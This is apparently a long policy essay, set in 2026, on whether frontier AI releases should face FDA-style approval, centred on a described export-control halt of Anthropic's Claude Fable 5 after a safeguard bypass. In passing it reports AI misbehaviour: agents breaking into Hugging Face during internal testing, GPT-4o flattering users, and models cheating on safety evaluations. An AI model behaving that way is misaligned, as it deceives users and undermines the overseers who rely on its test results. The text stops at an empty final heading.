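Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the Act removed software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also removed some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can independently check the reasons for the advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this last exclusion, so most AI tools for radiologists remain devices.

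The FDA couldn't regulate general-purpose models even if Congress repealed all these exclusions, because their developers don't sell them for a medical purpose. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the FDA acknowledges that foundation models, which other companies adapt for many tasks, are not generally intended as devices.

The agency kept to this position in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, and the FDA would not evaluate the foundation model separately. A model's developer could file information about it with the FDA and let device makers refer to that file. Because filing would be voluntary, the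 agency might learn only what the developer chose to disclose about the model, even when the model is used in a medical device.

The FDA's jurisdiction over software therefore depends on the software's advertised purpose, and the risks that worry supporters of a release-halt power mostly come from non-medical uses. The agency may have jurisdiction over a fairly harmless app for measuring moles, but it has none over a model that can help someone attack a power grid.

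The FDA could try to stretch its existing powers to cover AI models, but a similar attempt with tobacco failed. In 1996 it claimed that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug, nicotine. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that Congress had not given the FDA authority over tobacco, and Congress did not grant it until 2009. The FDA's chances would be worse today. In 2024, as the AI Now Institute describes, the Court ruled that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Since 2022 the Court has also required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, and whether to stop a frontier model is probably such a question. The institute recommends writing into the statute that the agency may interpret its unclear terms, which would help any agency given the power, new or old.

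### What the FDA has learned from medical AI

The FDA has more experience judging AI products than most regulators. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, it authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and only ten in the first ten years, but 253 in 2024. Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, counted 1,614 entries on the agency's list in September 2026. Most of the devices help doctors in radiology, cardiology or neurology, for example by marking a suspicious area on a scan.

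Of the 1,247 devices on the list in July 2025, 1,195 (96 percent) reached the market through a procedure called 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, by comparing their intended use, technology and performance. This often doesn't require a new clinical trial. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take a route called De Novo classification, and a high-risk one needs full premarket approval, with clinical evidence.

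Clearing a model by comparing it with an earlier one could work well for a minor chatbot update. It is much less useful for a new frontier model, which matters to a regulator because it may do things that no earlier model could. Such a model could resemble its predecessor in most respects and still be better at hacking.

The FDA's most useful invention for AI may be the predetermined change control plan. Ordinarily, a manufacturer that changes a device significantly has to apply to the agency again. Under such a plan, the company states in its original application which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. For example, the maker of a program that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it reaches a stated accuracy on a fixed set of test scans. If the new version passes, the company can release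 it without another application.

The FDA proposed these plans in 2019 and accepted the first ones as early as 2020, according to Covington. Congress explicitly authorised them in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance on their use for AI devices in August 2025. An AI regulator could use the same approach for changes that a developer can describe in advance, such as stronger filters against questions about weapons. The approach would not work for a newly trained frontier model, because the developer often can't predict what the model will be able to do.

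The FDA lacks experience with the kind of model at issue. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that as of September no device on the list used generative AI or a large language model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the agency has mostly dealt with systems that make predictions or adapt to new data. Its reviewers know how to check whether a program misses tumours in older patients, but they have had little reason to find out whether a model can break into a computer network or conceal what it can do.

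This work is at an early stage. The August discussion paper contains 26 questions for the public, including what outcomes to measure and how many cases a test needs. Its main proposal is to assess a device's competence first on standard tests and then on clinical cases, an approach the FDA says was inspired by how physicians train. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds most of the suggested methods reasonable but objects that the paper omits the more basic question of how a company should set the pass mark for a product whose answers vary. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, and the history of change plans makes years seem more likely.

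Congress could still give the FDA authority over frontier models and money to hire specialists. But those specialists would be new to the agency, which has just lost virtually all its senior career officials. The FDA could teach the specialists how to run an orderly review, though another agency could learn that from the FDA without taking on its disputes over food, drugs and vaccines.

### A certification process for models

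*Certified Safe* (2024) details how another agency could copy the method. It uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company can't market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The proposal borrows mainly from the FAA's procedure for certifying new types of aircraft, although the popular comparison is with medicines. It places a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, but says the process could work equally well in another agency, old or new.

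Under this proposal, a developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. It would have to describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would grow, and show that its safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a certificate stating how the developer could deploy it and what monitoring had to continue.

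A regulator has reason to require permission before training, even if its power is meant to cover releases, because once someone steals a finished model's weights, the model has in effect been released, whatever the regulator later decides. Requiring permission that early would also give the regulator some control over internal testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

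*Certified Safe* supports its choice of aviation by noting that US commercial flights had caused only two deaths since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in the two 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had certified the aircraft after letting Boeing employees do much of the checking. An AI regulator short of specialists would be similarly tempted to rely on the developer's staff.

### Can a model be tested like a drug?

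Drug approval works because a pill has a fixed composition, so the one sold in five years will be the same as the one in the trial. Its approved uses are known in advance, doctors broadly agree on what counts as success, and a controlled trial can show whether the pill achieves it. AI models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

A regulator can identify a model precisely, since its weights are a computer file and any change to the file is detectable. But the same weights can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are one model with different safeguards, and a model that can only answer questions poses less risk than one that can also run programs and send messages. The regulator would therefore have to approve the model together with its safeguards and tools, much as the FDA wants to evaluate the finished device. This wouldn't work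 for open weights, because anyone who downloads the file can choose different safeguards and tools.

It is harder to agree on endpoints, the outcomes that decide whether a trial has succeeded. Researchers testing a heart-failure drug can count deaths and hospital admissions. They can also measure whether a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but there is no accepted way to convert that result into a number of people harmed. *Certified Safe* treats writing a complete list of requirements as one of its main unsolved problems, citing *An FDA for AI?* (2024) by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines. Drug reviewers can also weigh benefits against risks more easily, because the patient who risks the side effects is usually the one who hopes to get better. A criminal may use a model to hurt people who get no benefit from it.

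Testers have some advantages over doctors. They can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon, repeat an experiment easily and try dangerous requests without risking a patient. But even thousands of tests can miss a failure that matters. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without one failure, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its true failure rate at about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. At 100 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble real ones, and a determined attacker will look for requests that the testers didn't think of.

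In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had gone well. It did so although some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off. Users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release. The company said that its release checks had not specifically tested for flattery. An outside regulator using the same tests would probably have approved the update too.

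GPT-4o's flattery is a single failure, so it doesn't establish how often tests mislead, and many of the tests that models pass do reflect how they later behave. Still, the UK AI Security Institute found models cheating in its evaluations, which suggests that the problem goes beyond a missing test. A better test would have caught GPT-4o's flattery, but a model that cheats could make the regulator's other results unreliable too.

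For medical devices, Lenz describes a partial remedy called shadow deployment, in which a system runs on real patients' data but no one acts on its answers. A limited preview of a frontier model can similarly show the developer how real users behave before millions have access. Neither can fully reproduce a public release, and the people most likely to misuse a model are especially unlikely to have joined its preview.

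The FDA can test a drug against a stated use, although US doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for something else. A general-purpose model has no stated use to test against. The FDA gives the example of a single foundation model that supports both a tool for finding tumours in biopsy images and a chatbot that discusses the results. It warns that if a device's uses have no clear limits, the agency may struggle even to decide which rules apply.

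The AI Now Institute makes a related objection to selecting models by computing power, arguing that harm depends heavily on where people use a system. *Certified Safe* prefers a computing threshold because it keeps the number of applications small, and this seems a sensible starting point for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the threshold would need frequent revision. By late 2023, Mistral-7B outperformed Gopher, the best model of 2021, with one-fortieth as many parameters, so a fixed threshold could soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

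Drug approval is least suited to handling updates after release. A developer can change a hosted model's instructions, filters or weights overnight, and the makers of products built on it may not know. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device manufacturers could detect such changes, through contracts or technical means. It also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That approach makes sense for a hosted model, which the developer can correct or withdraw. According to Lenz, the FDA has endorsed the same approach in writing for other devices but has been reluctant to use it.

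### Ten months of review, seven weeks in the lead

The FDA's standard target for reviewing a drug application is ten months, but the leading frontier AI model usually changes much sooner than that. The research group Epoch AI ranks models on its Capabilities Index, which combines their benchmark scores. It found that the top position had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Ten months is about 43 weeks, so six models in a row could take and lose the lead during one review.

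A model could still be worth selling by the time the regulator approved it, because companies go on selling models that have lost the lead. Customers would therefore lose less from each delay than the comparison suggests. Companies also release many models that never take the lead, so the regulator would receive applications more often than every seven weeks.

If every developer had to wait ten months, the lead would probably still change about as often, but the public would see each change ten months later. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so users would be limited to models about 12 points below the best that companies had built. That gap is slightly larger than the 10 points between OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, and its o3, from April 2025. In early 2026 the best open models were less than a year behind the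 best closed ones, so making only closed models wait ten months would remove most of their lead.

The earlier formula, p × H > c × T, roughly shows when such a wait is justified. If the harm is $1 billion and delay costs $1 million a day, a 300-day review costs $300 million and is worth it only if it has a better than 30 percent chance of averting the harm. Few models are likely to be that dangerous. If the harm is $100 billion, the chance needs to exceed only 0.3 percent, which is much more plausible for a frontier model but almost impossible to measure. Approval also delays every model above the threshold, so p has to be an average across all of them, including the harmless ones.

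An AI agency would not have to take ten months. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) clearance in 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. An AI regulator could also borrow the 30-day window that the FDA has for objecting to a drug trial. On the same figures as before, a 30-day wait would be worthwhile if it had at least a 3 percent chance of averting a $1 billion harm, and the regulator could extend it for the few models that worried its testers. *Certified Safe* proposes saving more time by having the regulator and developer agree on tests while the model is still in training. A 30-day wait with a power to object seems to suit hosted models better than full approval. Longer reviews would be easier to justify for open weights, because the regulator cannot withdraw them after release.

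Delaying a release can also make it safer if people use the time well. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave selected partners access so that they could fix their systems before a public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other models and researchers may have found some of them, but at least part of the increase probably came from defenders using the time before public release.

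### Delay, capture and barriers to entry

Critics of approval doubt that a regulator would keep its reviews short. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whose essay on an "FDA for algorithms" the AI Now Institute quotes, call licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, argues that officials who don't understand a new technology demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves from blame. As evidence, he notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, four fewer than the year before, although more drugs were in trials than before the pandemic.

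Those figures are weak evidence, because approvals also fall when fewer drugs work. His point about blame is stronger. Fear of blame already gives drug reviewers a reason to be too slow, and it would probably be greater for an official who might approve a model that later helped someone kill people.

Defenders of approval reply that AI companies face the opposite pressure. *Certified Safe* argues that developers gain most from reaching the market first, while the public bears much of the risk. The AI Now Institute adds that fines have become a minor expense for the largest technology companies. It attributes the FDA's power to the fact that companies can't sell a drug without the agency's consent, which also forces them to produce safety evidence they might otherwise never collect. The FDA's history supports that claim, since companies ran few rigorous trials of effectiveness before Congress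 required them in 1962.

Approval could also protect the leading companies from competition. The direct cost is unlikely to keep rivals out. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, so a fee like the FDA's, at over $4 million, would add only about 4 percent. Delay would be harder on a start-up with no other product to sell than on Google, which has advertising revenue. A high computing threshold would exempt most small developers, but not new companies trying to compete at the frontier, which the leading companies have most reason to fear. *Certified Safe* suggests subsidies for smaller firms, but these could cover the paperwork more easily than the lost months.

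The AI Now Institute worries about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, as much as opponents of regulation do. It criticises the FDA's practice of negotiating its fees with drug companies, and warns that AI approval could turn into "check-box certification", in which a company passes a fixed list of tests and then presents the certificate as proof of safety, even if the tests missed the main danger. Rotating the tests and keeping some secret would help. So would paying for reviews from general taxation, though Congress would then have to approve the funding every year.

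An AI agency would also face a constitutional challenge that drug reviewers rarely do. Developers decide what a model is trained on and which requests it refuses, and the AI Now Institute warns that courts may treat some of those decisions as editorial choices protected by the First Amendment. It suggests that a law would be safer if it regulated a model's sale rather than its marketing. A halt based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks would probably be easier to defend than one based on the opinions in its output, so limiting the grounds for a halt to a narrow list of dangerous abilities has legal as well as practical advantages.

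*Certified Safe* goes further and argues that any regulator able to order recalls is already, in effect, an approval regulator. That overstates the case. A company that fears a recall may well consult the regulator before a release, but it can also take the chance that no one will notice a problem. If it needs approval, it can't sell the model until the regulator is convinced, so an agency with poor tests would block good models along with bad ones.

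## The US halt of Claude Fable 5 and the White House review of new models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, which it had released to the public days earlier, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Ten days before, President Trump had signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary. Congress had never created a power to halt AI releases, so officials used export controls, which are meant to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands.

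### From an "FDA for AI" to voluntary review

In early May, Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council at the White House, compared a planned review of AI models with the approval of medicines. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the White House was then studying an executive order to set up security reviews before release. Görgen (2026) describes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* the opposition from David Sacks, who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March. Sacks argued on television for strengthening American computer systems instead of constraining American companies. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly played down Hassett's remarks within the administration.

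The draft order that leaked later in May had little in common with drug approval. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and a clause ruled out mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, would do the testing. Görgen considers the choice of the NSA the biggest departure from the FDA model, because an intelligence agency works in secret, while the FDA publishes evaluations and companies can challenge its decisions in court. But in exchange for that openness, the draft gained expertise, since the NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of cyber experts, as Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes.

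Trump planned to sign the order on May 21. The Washington Post, cited by Görgen, reported that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk each spoke to the president between the previous evening and that morning. Trump then postponed the ceremony, saying that the order "could have been a blocker" to the US lead over China. Zuckerberg and Musk, whose companies develop frontier models that the government might have reviewed, appear to have helped delay the review.

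The version Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, was milder still. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) explains that the order cut the government's early access from 90 days to at most 30 and does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for releasing models. Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary reviews. The order did not mention export controls.

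### How a rule about foreigners shut the model down for everyone

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Researchers had reported that users could bypass the model's safeguards. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world.

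This was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers export controls, uses such letters to tell one company privately that a certain export needs a licence. They take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used them to restrict shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

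BIS can also send these letters without consulting anyone. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). However, the ordinary way out of the restriction was to apply for an export licence, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review those applications.

Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to foreign students and workers in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, because a credit card or internet address can at most suggest where someone lives. According to an analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the company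 reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. That evening it disabled both models for all users, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer with that data could obey a second, similar order by cutting off only foreign users. That would do less commercial damage, but Americans could still misuse the model, which is an odd result if the model itself is the danger.

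The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours begging the company to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort". Anthropic said that officials had given it only spoken evidence and that the letter contained no details of their concern. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have spent hours pressing the company without putting their evidence in writing. But the company had no written explanation to respond to, whereas the FDA must explain a clinical hold in writing within 30 days.

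### How dangerous was the bypass?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's position as Sacks described it. Officials believed the bypass made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. They asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when the company refused.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed no capabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, lacked. It said the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal bypass. It added that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to such attacks, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop practically every frontier release. That last argument is a good one, because a standard that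 every model fails can't help a regulator decide which model to halt.

More than 100 cybersecurity leaders backed Anthropic in an open letter. Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* reports their claim that the restriction weakened American defenders and barely hindered attackers, because GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 had similar abilities. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and called the government's response an "own goal". Defenders who used the model at work had their own reasons to want it back, but they are also best placed to say what it added.

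These critics put p near zero in the earlier formula. If an attacker can switch to another model the same afternoon, halting Fable 5 prevents almost no harm, however large H is.

The government still had reason to worry. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5 from the public because it thought general release was too dangerous, and a bypass that worked broadly would have given every user something close to Mythos 5. The dispute therefore depends on how broadly the bypass worked, which outsiders can't determine because the government has published no technical finding.

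### Eighteen days to clear the models

Lutnick partly relented on June 26. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. For the previous two weeks, Anthropic's foreign staff had needed a licence to use the models. Rozenshtein had warned that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

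The second letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5. On June 30 Lutnick wrote again to say that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access worldwide on July 1.

Commerce acted quickly compared with the regulators of aircraft and medicines, both in halting the models and in letting them return. The models went offline within hours of the letter and came back after 18 days, while the 737 MAX was grounded for about twenty months. But the median leading model keeps its place at the top for only seven weeks, and the halt lasted more than a third of that time. Customers also couldn't plan around the halt, because nobody had said in advance what Anthropic had to prove.

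Anthropic negotiated in private and did not sue. The Atlantic Council reports that Lutnick's final letter recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, with Mythos 5 confined to approved US organisations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards, which divert requests to weaker models more often. The halt therefore did more than postpone any danger. But Sexton (2026) objects in *Check Before Launch* that the administration never explained which changes had made the model safe enough. Another developer in the same position would therefore not know which changes would be sufficient.

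Some of the harm from the halt may outlast it. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators warned in August that customers and allies might turn to Chinese models if Washington could switch off American ones without notice. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after June 12. This is weak evidence, since share prices rise for many reasons, but a business that has lost a tool in the middle of a job has good reason to keep a second supplier.

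To prevent a repeat, the Atlantic Council proposes that officials produce a written finding of broad, continuing harm before they suspend a widely used model, and send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal. The time limit would not have affected the June order, which lasted only 18 days. The written finding would have mattered much more, because officials would have had to explain what made Fable 5 more dangerous than GPT-5.5.

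### Is using a model an export?

The June 12 letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter did not specify what military-intelligence use the models served. It is also unclear how the regulation could justify cutting off civilian users elsewhere, such as a lawyer in Canada.

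A more basic difficulty is that users of a hosted model never receive its weights. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS had no such power.

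The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a second model on the answers. If a rival can copy a model's abilities this way, then giving it access may amount to handing over the technology. But according to Harvard Law Review, the export rules treat a similar case the opposite way. Giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled form of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

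Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might themselves need a licence, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This argument could support an order to block certain answers, but it fits Lutnick's letter badly, since he restricted two whole models and named no controlled item that they helped to build.

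Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had access to the text, called the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The letter's wording favours the more sceptical view.

The government could have tried sanctions law, which covers some cloud services, but that law forbids controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. Mayer Brown describes a more orderly option under the export rules, in which BIS would publish a control listing the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know which models BIS wanted to control, but BIS would still have to show that using a model counts as exporting it.

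### Why courts can do little about an export order

*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. The law supports the description "least answerable". Most federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public comment on new rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. The export-control statute, as published on GovInfo, exempts functions carried out under it from those requirements, with narrow exceptions.

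The "arbitrary and capricious" test that Judge Corcoran applied in the phenformin case comes from the part of the Act that doesn't apply to export controls, so a developer who thinks BIS misread the evidence can't ordinarily ask a judge to review the agency's reasoning.

The developer can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but courts make the second claim hard to prove. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington heard a case from a Xinjiang yarn maker that Commerce had put on its export blacklist. The company had to show that the department had plainly overstepped a clear limit in the statute, and was denied an injunction.

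In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended repealing the same exemption in the export law of the time. It agreed that exports are a sensitive subject and wanted court review that burdened foreign policy as little as possible. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018. The exemption is easier to defend for a shipment of missile parts than for a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use.

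On June 23 one customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm to its business "existential". Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by any statute that could support it, and that Congress must clearly authorise a decision with such large economic effects. The exemption leaves such claims open, and Legion's is stronger than most because of the doubts about whether access is an export. But the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so it can argue that the court has nothing left to decide.

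Something similar happened with encryption software in the 1990s. SAN (2026) recounts how Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, challenged rules that required him to get an export licence before publishing a program online. A panel of appeals judges ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing finished. An agency that loosens its rules before a final ruling can make the same legal argument in a later case.

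### The customer-by-customer preview of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. SAN, citing the Guardian, reports that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Two White House offices, for cyber policy and for science and technology, had asked for the limited release. Lutnick personally pressed Sam Altman to get other agencies' agreement before the limited release. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release in the coming weeks, and Altman told his staff that he didn't want to work this way in the long run.

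No known order required OpenAI to wait, so there was also little for a court to review. The company could formally have refused, but after watching Anthropic lose two models in an evening, it had a strong reason not to. At the July hearing, Kessler said developers had learned that BIS could restrict their models if they stayed outside the voluntary process. The FDA also gets most of its withdrawals without an order, but drug companies can read in the statute what the government would have to show.

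The preview is also evidence on whether the June order was a punishment. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label, finding that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the label was retaliation for its speech. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June export order. Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the same order if someone had reported a bypass of GPT-5.5.

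The restriction of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Yet OpenAI negotiated a gradual launch, while Anthropic had to shut down Claude Fable 5. Without public criteria, outsiders can't tell whether this difference is due to the models or to the companies' relations with the White House.

### A review with no published rules

Officially, the government does not approve releases. The June 2 order makes the review voluntary and requires no permit. The White House says it finished the review framework on August 1, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the text was still unpublished on October 13, and calls the result a de facto licensing system. Customers could not find out which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

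Under the executive order, Horizon explains, the director of the NSA decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, work with the NSA on the test and the review. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy before 2026 and became involved because of the threat to banks. CISA had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director. The order gives only a consulting role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the model-testing centre CAISI, and no role to BIS, which halted a model soon afterwards.

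The framework seems to have two large gaps. The test measures cyber abilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might escape review. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, it leaves out open models, which nobody can recall after release.

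In August, Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. On September 1 it sued Commerce, the Treasury and the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI for the preview. It argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers may have them. That fairly describes the GPT-5.6 preview, but whether it describes the normal procedure depends on the framework, which the public hasn't seen.

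The government has a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test. The Atlantic Council suggests keeping technical details classified where necessary but publishing the criteria that expose a company to restriction. The five senators asked for similar information in August, including how a company could submit evidence, how soon officials must decide and how the company could appeal. The government could disclose this information without helping developers cheat on its tests.

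### CAISI has the testers and BIS has the power

When a member of the House committee asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of Fable 5, Kessler said assessment was CAISI's job. He insisted that the June order was based on an evaluation of the risks. Sexton says it was not based on any systematic evaluation, and the government has released no evidence to the contrary.

CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. But Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Sexton gives its budget as $15 million, less than the FDA would collect in fees for four new drug applications. Estimates of what CAISI needs range from $84 million to $100 million a year.

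CAISI's legal position is weaker still. It can't restrict a model, developers can stop cooperating whenever they like, and no statute stops the commerce secretary from reorganising it. The secretary can also dismiss its director at will. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Collin Burns lost the director's job after the White House realised he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him in April and left in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start, and that the director of NIST took over as acting head.

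Burns's removal points to a problem for any AI regulator. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned at the companies that build them. An agency that refuses to hire these people protects its independence from industry but loses expertise. If it objects only to people from a company the White House dislikes, it loses political independence as well.

BIS has an enforcement staff and a far larger budget than CAISI, but its AI work has mostly concerned chips. It asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, an increase nearly twelve times CAISI's budget, but more investigators wouldn't help it judge whether a bypass was broad or narrow. The Atlantic Council proposes letting CAISI evaluate models and allowing BIS to restrict one only on a written CAISI finding. This would tie BIS's authority to CAISI's expertise, but the Council acknowledges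 that it might also make companies tell CAISI less. The duty to submit a model for review therefore shouldn't depend on what its developer volunteers.

### One department to promote, test and halt

Commerce also has the job of helping American companies sell abroad. In May 2025 it scrapped a Biden-era rule on exports of chips and model weights, saying it "stifled American innovation". That July, Trump told the department to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. Less than a year later, the department barred all foreigners from using two leading American models.

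A department that knows the industry may be better at estimating what a halt costs. But if it measures its success by AI exports, it has a reason to underrate a model's dangers before launch. Once it has halted a model, it can also demand concessions before letting it return. The reported terms in Anthropic's case all concern security, and there is no sign that Lutnick asked for anything else, but the negotiations were private, so other demands would have been hard to detect.

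Lutnick, who oversees both CAISI and BIS, signed the letters to Anthropic and lobbied Altman over GPT-5.6. The president can fire him at will, and House Democrats are investigating whether his family's links to Nvidia shares affected his decisions. No official independent of the White House had to agree to the June order.

Industry influence is a risk for any agency that replaces this system, but Rasser argues that the current system already suffers from it, because officials can act on unverified private claims from companies. A new agency would hear similar claims, and would do better only if it had to test them before acting.

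### The Super Intelligence Force

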